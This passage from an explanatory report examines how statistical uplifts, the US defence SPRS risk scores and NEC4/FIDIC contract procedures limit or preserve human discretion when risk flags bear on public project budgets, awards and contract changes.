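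No full evaluation of either tool seems to be public. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) gives general guidance to the committees that oversee AI in public bodies, but does not audit these tools. Departments also publish records of how they use algorithmic tools under a government transparency standard, which the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* describes as mandatory for all departments. No record for Scout appears to be public, but this may not breach the standard, which covers only certain uses of tools now in operation.

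The Infrastructure and Projects Authority (NISTA's predecessor) and its partners had already warned in *Data Analytics and AI in Government Project Delivery* (2024) that people might accept AI outputs without question or dismiss them without consideration. The government says Scout supports NISTA's assessors and does not replace them, and the review guidance makes the team responsible for the rating. Neither statement specifies how many of Scout's sources a reviewer should check, or whether to record a reason for ignoring one of its suggestions.

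NISTA's *Data and Information Security* (2026), updated in August, tells reviewers how to email, post and fax project documents, and warns that anyone who keeps them after a review may lose their accreditation. It contains no rules on putting those documents into an AI tool.

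## Budgets set by a statistical rule

In 2003 the UK Treasury made government departments raise the cost estimates of major projects by a percentage based on how far similar projects had overrun, a method called reference class forecasting. Reviewers have less say under this rule than they do with the flags in Hong Kong or at NISTA, because the percentage goes straight into the estimate whatever they think of the project. UK transport budgets have been accurate on average since then, although the evidence that the rule caused this is weaker than its advocates suggest. The rule determines only how much money a project's owner sets aside, not what the owner owes a contractor.

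### From past overruns to a budget

Estimators usually work out a project's cost from its parts and add an allowance for each risk they can think of. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the inside view, and advised forecasters to also take an outside view by looking at how similar ventures had turned out. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* does this in three steps:

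1. Collect a "reference class" of similar finished projects.
2. Calculate how far each one's final cost was above or below its estimate, after removing inflation, and put the results in order.
3. Decide what chance of exceeding the budget is acceptable, and find the uplift (the percentage to add to the new estimate) that would have kept enough of the past projects within budget.

The study gathered records of 25 road projects that each cost more than HK$100 million. It had usable figures for 18 of them at Category C, the stage when a project first enters the government's programme. Their final costs differed from the early estimates, which excluded any allowance for risk, by these percentages:

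−52, −47, −37, −33, −32, −7, +1, +1, +14, +18, +29, +31, +32, +43, +47, +52, +62, +68

Twelve of the 18 projects overran. An uplift of about 14% would have covered half of the 18, and one between 43% and 47% would have covered about four-fifths. The study fits a smooth curve to the data, which gives an uplift of 13% for a 50% chance of overrunning and 44% for a 20% chance. A new road with an early estimate of HK$500 million would therefore get a budget of HK$565 million or HK$720 million, depending on how much risk the government accepts.

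The uplifts shrink as the design progresses and the estimates improve.

| Stage of the estimate | Uplift for a 50% chance of overrunning | Uplift for a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Category C: enters the programme | +13% | +44% |
| Category B: design and investigation | +7% | +34% |
| Category A: ready for tender | −1% | +14% |

The study tested the uplifts by leaving out each project in turn and checking whether an uplift based on the other 17 would have covered its overrun. The 50% uplift covered 9 of the 18 projects and the 20% uplift covered 14, and the study presents this as validation. But the 50% uplift is the median overrun of the other 17 projects, so it will always cover the nine projects with the lowest overruns and miss the other nine. The first result was therefore guaranteed. A real test would apply the uplifts to roads built later.

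Organisations with many projects often budget for the median overrun on each, which leaves a 50% chance of overspending, and expect underspends to pay for overspends. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021), a review for the UK Department for Transport, points out that they should use the mean overrun instead, because a few disasters can cost more than many small underspends save. For rail projects the median overrun is 19% and the mean is 30%, so a government that budgeted for the median on 100 projects estimated at £100 million each could expect to be about £1.1 billion short.

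### Why advocates limit discretion

Advocates of the method do not trust project teams to set their own allowances. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019) found, in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, that 77% of past hydroelectric dams had overrun their budgets. The typical overrun was 32%, and overruns had not improved in 60 years. If the errors were random, underspends would be as common as overspends, and estimators would presumably have learned from their mistakes.

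Flyvbjerg and Budzier blame optimism and strategic bias. Optimism leads planners to sincerely underestimate cost, time and risk. Strategic bias arises because a low estimate helps a project win funding, and the politicians who approve it have often left office before the final cost is known. Contractors also have reason to bid low if the penalties for a later overrun are small compared with the profit.

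A sophisticated risk analysis can still be too optimistic. Before the Niagara Tunnel in Ontario was built, its owner calculated that an extra CAD 96 million and 36 weeks would give the tunnelling contract a 90% chance of meeting its targets. The boring machine then advanced about 6 metres a day instead of the planned 14.5. The whole project, budgeted at CAD 985 million, cost about CAD 1.5 billion and finished 42 months late.

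A team can always find reasons why its project is different, so both the Hong Kong study and Flyvbjerg and Budzier say that anyone who adjusts the uplift needs hard evidence that the project is more or less risky than past ones. Otherwise, the adjustments would bring back the optimism that the uplift is meant to correct.

Research in psychology also supports limiting discretion. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas did as well or better in nearly every study. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies on health and human behaviour and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. Since the two were often about equally accurate, a formula's main advantage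 may be that it costs less to use and is consistent. These studies did not cover construction budgets, where a formula may rest on only 18 past projects.

### Choosing the comparison projects

As with Hong Kong's flags, someone has to choose which past projects to compare, and the choice can greatly change the budget. Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) covers 149 building projects worldwide, some dating back to 1851. To keep the chance of an overrun to 20%, a new building would need an uplift of 84% based on all 149 projects, but only 42% based on the 25 in the UK. The difference for a £100 million station is £42 million. The UK projects are more relevant, but 25 is a small sample for estimating rare, large overruns.

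*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, describes the same trade-off. A broad class mixes unlike projects, while a narrow one may be too small for reliable statistics. Some projects, such as a fusion power plant, have almost no precedents.

The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured from. Suppose a road is estimated at £100 million when ministers approve it and £130 million when the contract is signed, and it ends up costing £143 million. The overrun is 43% measured from approval but 10% measured from the contract. According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier, the most common error in these forecasts is to use data on contract variations to set budgets at an earlier stage, which makes the uplift far too small.

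An owner can prevent project teams from choosing a favourable class by fixing the classes in advance. The Department for Transport's *TAG* workbook partly does this by publishing standard curves for promoters of transport schemes. The curves come from Oxford Global Projects, whose database grew out of one built by Flyvbjerg, the method's leading advocate. Outsiders cannot fully check the curves because the data are confidential, which prevented De Reyck and colleagues from replicating the analysis.

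### Will people spend the extra money?

Another objection is that people will spend a larger budget because it is there. The Hong Kong study found no strong evidence of this, and half of its projects spent less than their early budgets, which included allowances for risk. An official at the UK transport department also told the researchers in 2012 that the uplifts were proving too high compared with actual costs. This underspending eases the concern about waste, but it also means that money sat idle.

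The advocates' answer is to limit how much of the reserve each manager can spend, as Crossrail did. The Hong Kong study suggests letting the contract manager spend up to 10% of the estimate and the project manager another 10%, with a further 20% held for the whole portfolio. On the HK$500 million road, each manager would control HK$50 million and would have to ask for any of the remaining HK$100 million. At Heathrow's Terminal 5, contractors received a share of the unspent reserve as a bonus, which gave them a reason not to spend it.

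Planners can also game the rule by lowering the estimate to which the uplift applies. If ministers will not approve a road above HK$600 million, a planner who expects a base cost of HK$500 million could report HK$417 million, which a 44% uplift would raise to about HK$600 million. Only an independent check of the base estimate would catch this.

### The dispute over causes

Critics such as Peter Love argue that complexity, uncertainty and ordinary error explain many overruns better than bias does. Large projects have teams of estimators, who may correct each other's optimism, and some studies have found that estimators are too pessimistic. Cantarelli and colleagues consider the question far from settled.

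Overruns could also arise without bias. Suppose ten proposed roads have estimates that are randomly too high or too low, and a government approves the three that look cheapest. Those three are more likely to have been underestimated, so they will tend to overrun even though every estimator was honest and realistic.

If similar roads typically cost 13% more than their early estimates, adding a 13% uplift is sensible whether the cause is optimism, selection or bad ground. The cause matters more for predicting whether the pattern will continue. A government that starts investigating the ground properly may no longer need the old uplift, and planners who deliberately understate costs may adapt to a new rule. Flyvbjerg once expected the method to do little where politics was the main problem. Kahneman thought it could still help, as long as independent agencies did the checking.

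### Results since uplifts became compulsory

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) provides the best evidence on compulsory uplifts. It covers 39 large UK transport projects approved by the government after 2003 and finished before 2019. They overran by 5% on average, compared with 38% for 50 large public projects in an earlier Treasury study. The UK set these budgets to give a 50% chance of staying within them, and 62% of the projects did. In the US, where planners aimed for 70% without using these uplifts, 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget.

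Part of the improvement is arithmetic, because the budgets include the uplift. A project that costs £138 million is 38% over a £100 million budget but only 5% over a £131 million one, though the taxpayer pays the same. The figures are therefore evidence that budgets became more realistic, which was the aim, but not that projects became cheaper.

The before-and-after comparison has other weaknesses. The earlier projects came from public procurement generally, while 35 of the later 39 were roads, which tend to overrun less than many other types. Park counted only completed projects and only cost increases after the design was finished, so the data leave out the worst failures and much of the early cost growth. The comparison with the US helps, but the two countries may differ in other ways.

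Individual UK results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. A reserve held across many projects can absorb this variation, but a small council with one large bridge project cannot rely on the average.

Other results are mixed. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, followed Denmark's Signalling Programme and found that the method did not make its estimates more accurate. One case cannot refute a rule that allows for some overruns, but it shows that people with a stake in the result can still influence the estimate. Cantarelli and colleagues also describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Applying the method would have stopped some bad projects but also rejected good ones, without improving the portfolio's overall economic performance.

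De Reyck and colleagues still consider the method the most suitable for early estimates, when little detail is available. They ask for a test of its predictions against actual costs since 2004, and think machine learning could do better once a project has a detailed plan.

### The UK rules in 2026

*The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on assessing spending proposals, still requires officials to adjust their estimates at the start of an appraisal, raising those for cost and time and lowering those for benefits. They should base the percentages on their own organisation's past errors, or on those of similar public bodies. Homes England, the government's housing agency, commissioned a study of such errors in 2022. Bodies without such evidence can use the generic percentages in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013).

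Officials need judgement again as the project develops, because they should reduce the adjustment in proportion to the risk they have prevented. Suppose a £100 million project has a £40 million adjustment, and its team pays for a ground survey that it believes removes a quarter of the risk. The adjustment falls to £30 million. If the survey removed only a tenth of the risk, the adjustment should have been £36 million, and the team's optimism has left the project £6 million short. Cantarelli and colleagues find no statistical basis for deciding how much a given precaution should reduce the adjustment.

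The remaining sum does not normally go to the project. The UK government insures itself, so the organisation uses the figure to plan its reserves. Officials weigh the adjusted cost against benefits, risks and effects on different groups before advising ministers, so it does not by itself decide whether a project goes ahead.

### What the reserve does not settle

A rule suits this decision because the owner sets aside its own money before work starts and can release what it does not need. Paying a contractor more is different because it depends on the contract.

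Suppose the contractor on the HK$500 million road hits unexpected rock and asks for another HK$60 million. The government may owe nothing if the contract makes the contractor responsible for ground conditions, or the full amount if the government bears that risk, however much of its HK$220 million reserve is left. Nobody can tell which applies from an uplift based on 18 other roads. At Niagara, a larger reserve would have made the extra cost easier to pay, but the owner would still have had to renegotiate the tunnelling contract, as it did in 2009.

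## The US defence risk score that officials must consider but need not follow

The US Department of Defense requires officials to consider a risk score before they award a contract, but lets them disagree with it. They have more freedom than British planners, who must add a percentage for past overruns to their estimates, and less than NISTA's staff, who have no published duty to respond to a flag. The score comes from the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS) and affects who wins a contract, but not how it is handled afterwards. The Air Force has lost two bid protests after its officials skipped part of the check, while the Navy won one in which an officer read the report and disregarded it.

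### What the system rates

SPRS calculates its ratings from government records of past contracts, which does not necessarily require AI. To judge a product's price, for example, it works out an "Expected Range" from what the government has paid before, which ordinary statistics can do. The Air Force explained this method to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests from losing bidders, in *MicroTechnologies LLC* (2025).

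The defence purchasing rules on the system, *Subpart 204.76*, define three ratings.

| Rating | What it measures | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Item risk | The probability that a product, in its intended use, will cause safety problems, harm a mission or lose money | Products |
| Price risk | Whether a proposed price is consistent with past prices | Products and services |
| Supplier risk | The probability that an award will lead to poor performance or supply chain problems | Products and services |

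When the Department of Defense proposed its current rule, critics questioned whether its records were good enough to score anyone. The department replied in the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2023) that SPRS uses only the clearest ones. SPRS counts a delivery only if the record identifies the contractor and the type of product or service, and gives both a due date and an actual date. It counts an alert about a counterfeit or failed part only if the government issued the alert and included the supplier's code. These limits keep doubtful records out of the score, but they also exclude late deliveries that have no recorded due date.

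The supplier rating consists of a numerical score and a colour. Higher scores mean lower risk. GAO's *Mustang Survival Manufacturing, Inc* (2026) describes a Navy purchase of submarine escape suits in which the two bidders scored 333 and 303, compared with a median of 269. Both bidders were green, as are 70% of suppliers, so the colour did not help the Navy choose between them.

Officials use the ratings to compare bids, including bids for new orders under an existing contract. They also consider the supplier rating when deciding whether a company is fit to receive a contract. The subpart gives the ratings no role in contract variations, so if a supplier's score fell sharply halfway through a job, an official could not rely on these rules to cut the price or move the deadline. The score reflects the company's record on many contracts, so it is not a forecast for one project.

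### What the contracting officer must do

*204.7603 Procedures* (2026), a section of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), sets out the main duties. The contracting officer, who signs for the government, "shall consider" the price and supplier ratings in the award decision if the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS) has them. Since 17 February 2026, officers have used a replacement text in the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 4*, which changes "shall consider" to "must consider" but leaves the duties the same.

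For a product that SPRS can identify by a code, the officer takes these steps:

1. Before inviting bids, the officer makes sure that someone has searched for the product's item risk. If there is a warning, the officer must consider ways to reduce the risk, such as consulting the office that needs the product, tightening the description of the work or adding contract clauses.
2. When bids arrive, the officer considers whether each price fits past prices. The officer must not rely solely on the price rating to decide that a price is fair and reasonable.
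3. The officer must consider ways to deal with price risk. The listed options are to refuse the award unless further analysis justifies the price, to negotiate, or to use other standard techniques for testing prices.
4. The officer considers the supplier's record on quality and delivery. The rule lists no particular responses to a poor supplier score.

Suppose the government used to pay $600 for a pump and the best bid is now $900, which SPRS rates as a high price risk. The officer considers the rating, finds that the price of steel has risen and that this order is much smaller than earlier ones, and buys the pump. This complies with the rule, but paying the same $900 without opening the price report would not.

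If a bidder has no rating, the officer must not count this for or against the bidder. Otherwise a new company might struggle to win the first contract that would give it a record. The new company may still be at a disadvantage, because under this rule the officer can still give a rival credit for a good score.

### Why "considered" replaced "evaluated"

The Department of Defense proposed the rule in August 2020 and issued the final version in March 2023. The final version changed "evaluated" to "considered" in several places and added the sentence telling officers to use their discretion. The department explained that officers take the ratings into account within broader criteria, and that the ratings are not a separate criterion on which they must judge every bid. Neither change came from the public comments.

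The new wording prevents a weak score from automatically counting against a bidder, but it also makes the duty to consider the score harder to enforce. An officer who studies a report for an hour and one who glances at it for ten seconds could both say they had considered it. A losing bidder can more easily prove that the officer never ran the report than that the officer ran it and gave it too little thought.

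### How a supplier can challenge its record

SPRS updates its ratings daily. Suppliers can see their own ratings but not their rivals', and can challenge a rating by following the steps in the user's guide. Bradley, a US law firm, advises contractors to monitor their data and challenge any errors. A supplier has good reason to do this before it bids, since a correction after the award may come too late to affect the decision.

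### The Air Force protests

GAO decided two protests about the same Air Force order on 4 March 2025. Bradley, which represented one of the protesters, describes them as GAO's first decisions on this rule. The Air Force wanted communications support for an air and space operations centre, with staff in South Carolina and Qatar. Eight companies bid, and three of them received the top technical rating. Their prices were far apart:

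- Trace Systems: $121.4 million
- MicroTechnologies, which already held the work: $151.3 million
- SMS Data Products: $199.6 million

The Air Force considered MicroTechnologies' proposal marginally better than Trace's but not worth paying 25% more for, and chose Trace. Both losing companies protested.

The contracting officer had checked SPRS, where Trace's supplier score was green and the report showed no suspected counterfeits. But GAO's *SMS Data Products Group, Inc* (2025) records that the officer had not run the price risk report. MicroTechnologies argued that a price check would have shown that Trace's bid was far below what the government had been paying for the same work.

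The Air Force replied that SPRS had no price data for services because its price search needed product codes or stock numbers. It had relied on its own price analysis instead, and pointed out that the rule lets officers consider other relevant information. According to Bradley, GAO found the Air Force's analysis too poor to be a substitute, without deciding whether SPRS had the data or whether an agency could substitute its own analysis.

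Part of the trouble was an unexplained threshold. The Air Force questioned the pay Trace proposed for professional staff only if a rate was more than 8% below the existing contractor's rate, or below market data if that rate was unavailable. Under this test, the Air Force would question a cut in an engineer's pay from $100,000 to $91,000, but not a cut to $93,000. Six of Trace's nine professional rates initially failed. Trace raised its rates, and the Air Force accepted them all, including one that was still 11.2% too low.

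GAO objected that the Air Force had "mechanically flagged" rates without explaining why skilled staff would stay for up to 8% less pay. This omission was important because Trace hoped to hire as many of the existing workers as possible. For some other staff, the Air Force had compared Trace's combined wages and benefits with the existing contractor's wages alone. GAO called this an apples-to-oranges comparison because the existing contractor also paid benefits.

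GAO upheld both protests and recommended that the Air Force re-evaluate the bids and make a new decision. If another company won, GAO said the Air Force should end Trace's order for the government's convenience and give the work to the winner. GAO also recommended that the government pay the protesters' legal costs. It did not recommend giving either protester the contract, since a proper evaluation might still favour Trace.

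These decisions show that officials can fail in their duty by ignoring a score, even if they would be free to reject it. They leave open whether a missing price report alone is enough to overturn an award, because GAO also found other serious faults in the evaluation. In November 2025 GAO denied a challenge to the Navy's price risk analysis because the protester could not show that the analysis had unfairly damaged its chances of winning.

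### The price report the Navy set aside

The Navy's purchase of 998 submarine escape suits shows how an officer can properly reject a rating. RFD Beaufort offered them at $3,706 each and Mustang Survival at $3,875. The officer ran the price report, which showed no price risk, but noticed that the price history was wrong. Of the unit prices listed for 14 past purchases, eight were between $4,056 and $4,722, one was about $800,000, and five were above $1 million.

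The officer concluded that SPRS had recorded the price of whole batches as the price of one suit. For example, a batch of 240 suits at $4,400 each would appear as one suit costing $1,056,000. The 14 listed prices average more than $400,000, so a test based on that average would have accepted a suit at $50,000. The "no price risk" result was therefore not evidence that the price was reasonable, and an officer who trusted it could have made an omission error.

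Instead, the officer compared the two bids with each other and with the previous contract price. RFD Beaufort's bid was about 20% below that price. The Navy chose RFD Beaufort, although Mustang had the better supplier score. SPRS also rated the suits a high item risk because lifesaving equipment needs strict quality control, but this did not stop the purchase.

Mustang protested that the Navy should have written a substitute analysis once it found the price report unreliable. GAO disagreed. It distinguished the case from the SMS protest because the Navy had run the report, considered it and had a good reason not to rely on it.

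### Who may change the contract

Only an authorised contracting officer may modify a federal contract, and the FAR bars other officials from directing or encouraging a contractor to do work that should go through a modification. A project manager who sees a red flag and tells the contractor to add a night shift could therefore break the rule without signing anything.

A contractor that thinks an official has changed the contract without a signed document must notify the government in writing as soon as possible. The government can then confirm the change, cancel it or reply that there was no change. The contractor can therefore check an instruction that came from someone without authority or from an automated message.

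Some contract modifications need both parties' signatures, but a change order needs only the contracting officer's. It lets the officer alter certain parts of the work within the scope of the contract, and the contractor must usually proceed with the changed work even if the parties have not yet agreed on a price. An officer who issues one by mistake could therefore commit the government to paying for work it does not need.

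The FAR has several financial safeguards that a risk score does not replace. The officer should agree on the price before making a change if doing so would not harm the government's interests. If the cost could rise significantly and there is no time to negotiate, the officer must at least agree on a maximum price unless that is impractical. For most changes that need more money, the officer must first get confirmation that the funds are available.

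The officer's power is also limited. Under the rewritten opening part of the FAR, reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Part 1* (2025), whoever appoints a contracting officer must state clearly in writing what the officer can and cannot do. Within those limits, officers have "wide latitude to exercise business judgment", and they are responsible for seeking advice from engineers, lawyers and other specialists where appropriate. An engineer could use a model's forecast in that advice, but the officer would still have to decide whether to change the contract.

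The federal overhaul of 2025 and 2026 kept this arrangement. The rule on modifications moved from section 43.102 to 43.202, and the old text's statement that contracting officers "are empowered to execute" modifications became "may execute". The new wording appears in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 43 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025). *Subpart 1.6* (2026), an older text that was still in the official code in March 2026, also allows only contracting officers to sign contracts for the government.

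Two versions exist because agencies adopted the new text through class deviations, which are temporary departures from the code. Defence officers have used the new Part 1 since 1 February 2026, under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 1*. The government has since begun proposing permanent rules, including one for Part 1, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*.

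Software could prepare much of the paperwork for a modification. The Department of Defense treats an electronic or mechanically applied signature as an original, so a program could put an officer's signature on a change order. The officer would still have to make the decision, because applying the signature would not give the program the officer's authority.

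## What must happen before a construction contract is changed

A risk flag cannot by itself change the price or completion date of a construction contract. Under two widely used standard forms, NEC4 and FIDIC 2017, someone acting for the client must first decide that the client bears the risk of the problem, and then decide how much extra money or time it justifies. The main exception is in NEC4, where a contractor can get a change if the client's side misses its deadlines.

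Most of these decisions, which need a contracting officer in US federal contracts, fall to a project manager under NEC4 and to an "Engineer" under FIDIC. The client appoints both. NEC4's main form, the Engineering and Construction Contract, is common in British and Hong Kong public works. FIDIC's *Conditions of Contract for Construction* (2017), from the international federation of consulting engineers, is for works that the client has designed.

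### A late-steel flag under NEC4

Suppose a contractor is building a school under NEC4. The contract's Completion Date is 30 June, and the contractor plans to finish on 1 June. In January its software flags the structural steel as likely to arrive six weeks late. CECA's *NEC ECC High Level User Guide* (2025), from a British contractors' trade body, summarises the clauses behind the steps that could follow:

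1. The contractor sends the project manager an early warning. Each of them must warn the other of anything that could raise the price or delay completion. The warning has to go through the contract's agreed communication system, separately from any other notice, so an alert on a shared dashboard would probably not count.
2. Either of them can call a meeting to look for solutions. The project manager updates the Early Warning Register and sends it to the contractor within a week, as Gerrard and Waterhouse explain in *NEC4* (2025). Both helped to produce the NEC4 contracts.
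3. If the solution requires different work, the project manager instructs a change to the Scope, the document that describes the works. For example, the new Scope could use a size of beam that the steel fabricator has in stock. The contractor must obey.
4. The project manager notifies the contractor that the instruction is a compensation event, which entitles the contractor to an assessment of its effect on price and time.
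5. The contractor has three weeks to submit a quotation, and the project manager has two weeks to respond.
6. The project manager accepts the quotation or makes a separate assessment. The contract price and the Completion Date now change.
7. At the next assessment date, the project manager works out how much the client owes for the work done, and certifies the payment within a week.

Neither side owes the other anything as a result of the first two steps. The instruction in step 3 commits the client to paying for its effects, step 6 fixes the amount, and step 7 makes it payable. Under NEC4's fixed-price option, the client pays for an activity only after the contractor finishes it, so the money may arrive months after the project manager accepts the quotation.

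An instruction meant to help can cost the client money. If the contractor ordered the steel too late, it is responsible for the delay. But a change to the client's Scope is generally a compensation event whatever prompted it, so the client could have to pay for the new beams. The project manager can avoid an unexpected cost by asking for a quotation before deciding whether to give the instruction.

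Failing to give an early warning can cost the contractor money. Suppose the client is responsible for the late steel, and the contractor's software flagged the problem in January, but the contractor did not warn the project manager until March. If an experienced contractor could have given a warning in January, the project manager can assess the compensation event as if the contractor had done so. The contractor would then bear any cost that earlier action would have avoided.

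The contractor also has only eight weeks to notify many compensation events after becoming aware of them. CECA's *Lack of response, time-bars and deemed acceptances in NEC contracts* (2025) warns that a contractor who misses this limit loses the right to more money or time. The limit does not apply when the event is the project manager's instruction. A client might use a dated flag to argue that the contractor knew about a problem, but a forecast of late steel would not prove that the contractor knew the delay had already happened.

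### Cause, responsibility and price

The contractor may notify a compensation event before the steel is late, because NEC4 covers events that the contractor expects to happen. Under clause 61.4, the project manager must refuse any change if the event is the contractor's fault, is not expected to happen, has no effect on cost or completion, or is not listed in the contract as a compensation event. The flag is mainly evidence that the steel will be late, so the project manager must still decide whether the contractor is at fault, whether the delay affects cost or completion, and whether the contract lists it as a compensation event.

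Pinsent Masons' *Clarity on compensation events in Hong Kong SAR NEC forms can help* describes the 21 compensation events in the main list as risks carried by the client. In the school example, suppose the contractor can do other work during four of the six weeks, so the late steel moves the planned finish by only two weeks, from 1 June to 15 June. The same flag could lead to different results depending on the cause.

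| Why the steel is late | Who bears the risk | Completion Date |
|---|---|---|
| A machine broke down at the contractor's fabricator | Contractor | Stays at 30 June |
| The project manager was late replying about the steel drawings | Client | Moves to 14 July |
| The project manager ordered heavier beams | Client | Moves to 14 July |
| The client was supplying the steel and ordered it late | Client | Moves to 14 July |

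If the client is responsible for the delay, NEC4 measures it against the planned finish in the latest programme the project manager has accepted and adds it to the Completion Date, so the contractor keeps the spare time between its planned finish and its deadline. If the fabricator is responsible, the contractor uses up some of that time but still finishes before 30 June.

Delays often have several causes. If the project manager was three weeks late with the drawings and the fabricator then lost another three weeks, someone has to work out the effect of each delay. A forecast that the steel will be six weeks late does not separate the two delays. Construction Management's *Can AI be trusted to identify project liability risks* expresses doubt that AI is independent or accurate enough to apportion responsibility reliably. Newer models may be more accurate, but independence is harder to achieve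 because one of the parties usually chooses the software and supplies its data.

The price also needs its own evidence. Fenwick Elliott's *Forecast or fantasy* quotes NEC4's rule, which adds the actual cost of the affected work already done, the forecast cost of the work still to do, and a fee. If the delay requires £60,000 of extra crane hire and storage and the fee is 10%, the price rises by £66,000. A model might forecast that the £20 million school will cost 3% more than planned, but that £600,000 is not evidence of the price of this event.

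Once the project manager has accepted a quotation, the contract does not allow a revision just because the forecast was wrong. The client still pays £66,000 if the steel arrives only two weeks late, and the contractor bears the extra cost if it arrives ten weeks late. This gives contractors a reason to exaggerate the expected delay, and a contractor with several forecasting models might base its quotation on the one that predicts the longest delay.

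When the effects are too uncertain to forecast reasonably, the project manager can state an assumption, such as "the steel will arrive six weeks late", and correct the assessment if the assumption proves wrong. It is better to state an uncertain prediction as an assumption than to treat it as a fact in the quotation.

Hong Kong is building an AI system that could help with the cost evidence. *Hong Kong's digital innovations*, by Ho, So and Liu, describes software that sorts payment documents, extracts costs and looks for anomalies. Since April 2026 the government has required this software for public works that use NEC target contracts. Under these contracts, the client pays the contractor's allowable costs, and the two share any saving or overspend against a target. The government also plans a database of past costs to help assess compensation events.

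If a contractor quotes £8,000 a week for crane hire, such a database could show the project manager that it usually costs £4,000. That is a good reason to ask for an explanation, but this crane may be larger or the site harder to reach. Ho and colleagues, who work for the government department behind the system, present it as support for project managers.

### Who decides, and for whom

The NEC4 project manager acts for the client but cannot change everything in the contract. Gerrard and Waterhouse discuss a project manager who wanted to order a contractor to finish part of the works earlier because the client had asked for it. They say the contractor could ignore such an order "with impunity". Only the client and the contractor can add such a deadline, by agreeing to change the contract. A project manager alarmed by a risk flag therefore cannot bring a deadline forward without that agreement.

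The project manager can delegate actions to someone else, but only formally and in writing. Switching on an "auto-approve" setting in the contract software may not meet this requirement, and the contractor might reasonably ask who made the decision.

Under FIDIC, the Engineer may be a company, but Fenwick Elliott's *The Role of the Engineer in the FIDIC 2017 Editions* notes that a natural person must then have authority to act for it. Under clause 3.4, the Engineer can delegate many tasks to assistants, who must be suitably qualified natural persons. The clause does not let the Engineer delegate determinations, which are the formal decisions on claims and other matters that the parties have not settled.

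Under a FIDIC contract, the school's contractor would have to give notice of a claim within 28 days of becoming aware of the event, and full details within 84 days. The Engineer would then have up to 42 days to help the two sides agree and, if they did not, up to another 42 days to make a determination. Either side would then have 28 days to object. If everyone took the maximum time, the determination would come 24 weeks after the contractor became aware of the event. NEC4's standard periods for notifying, quoting and accepting add up to about six weeks from the contractor's notice.

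Clients sometimes require the Engineer to get their consent before using certain powers. They cannot require consent for determinations without changing FIDIC's standard terms, and Fenwick Elliott argues that such a change would badly affect how the contract works. The Engineer must also make determinations "neutrally". Howard Kennedy's *FIDIC 2017 Books Clause 3 The Engineer* explains that this is meant to require an even-handed and unbiased approach.

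FIDIC's neutrality rule does not cover other tasks, such as issuing interim payment certificates. English law goes further and requires contract administrators to act fairly and without bias, according to Fenwick Elliott's *The role of the engineer in FIDIC contracts*. It cites *Sutcliffe v Thackrah* (1974), in which a client sued its architects for certifying payments for defective work. The House of Lords held that the architects could be liable for negligence. Lord Reid explained that clients and contractors sign these contracts on the understanding that the architect will treat both sides fairly.

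In *Costain v Bechtel* (2005), a later case about an NEC contract, contractors on the Channel Tunnel Rail Link alleged that a manager had told the project manager's staff to disallow legitimate costs. The defendants argued that the contract's detailed rules left no room for a general duty of impartiality. Mr Justice Jackson was not persuaded, because the project manager still had to use judgement in applying the rules. However, he refused an injunction and, because the hearing was interim, did not finally decide the point.

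His reasoning is relevant to automated assessments because detailed rules still have to be applied to disputed facts. A project manager who rejected a claim because the client's software rated the contractor "high risk" would be judging the contractor's reputation rather than the cause of the late steel. Software could also make assessments unfair if the client set it to look for overcharging but not for costs the contractor had forgotten to claim.

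### Formulas that adjust the price automatically

Some contract payments do change without a fresh decision on responsibility. NEC4 has an optional clause for inflation, which links shares of the price to published indices. For each index, the adjustment is:

share of the price × (latest index − starting index) ÷ starting index

Suppose 30% of the school's price is linked to a steel index that has risen from 100 to 120, 50% is linked to a labour index that has risen from 100 to 104, and the other 20% is fixed. Steel adds 6% and labour adds 2%, so a £1 million payment rises by £80,000. Nobody has to establish why steel became more expensive, because the client and contractor agreed in advance to share the risk this way.

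Another optional clause makes the contractor pay delay damages, a fixed sum for each day it finishes late. At £5,000 a day, finishing on 14 July instead of 30 June would cost the contractor £70,000. If the project manager later moved the Completion Date to 14 July because the client had caused the delay, the client would have to repay the £70,000 with interest. The contractor would not owe any damages because of a forecast in January that the school would be late.

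Software can do these calculations, but they depend on facts people have recorded. The inflation clause uses an index that neither side controls, and the project manager has to certify the date the works were completed. The two sides may disagree about that date, for example if the building is open but the fire alarms do not work.

A client and contractor could in theory agree on a formula based on a risk score, such as a £5,000 deduction for every day the score exceeded 80%. The model's supplier could then change the amount owed by updating the model, and the contractor could lose money over a delay that never happened.

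### How silence can change an NEC4 contract

NEC4 sometimes treats a project manager's silence as acceptance, usually after the contractor has sent a reminder. CECA gives these periods:

| What the project manager must do | First deadline | Extra time after a reminder | Result of continued silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a programme | 2 weeks | 1 week | The programme counts as accepted |
| Reply to notice of a compensation event | 1 week | 2 weeks | The event counts as a compensation event |
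| Reply to a quotation | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | The quoted price and time take effect |
| Make a separate assessment | The time the contractor had to quote | 2 weeks | The contractor's rejected quotation takes effect |

If the project manager never replies, the contractor must send two reminders and wait at least seven weeks after notifying an event before the price changes. It takes three weeks to establish that there is a compensation event and another four to make the quotation binding. NEC's *Is silence deemed acceptance* confirms that under NEC3, the previous edition, a missed deadline in contract software does not by itself mean that a compensation event has been accepted.

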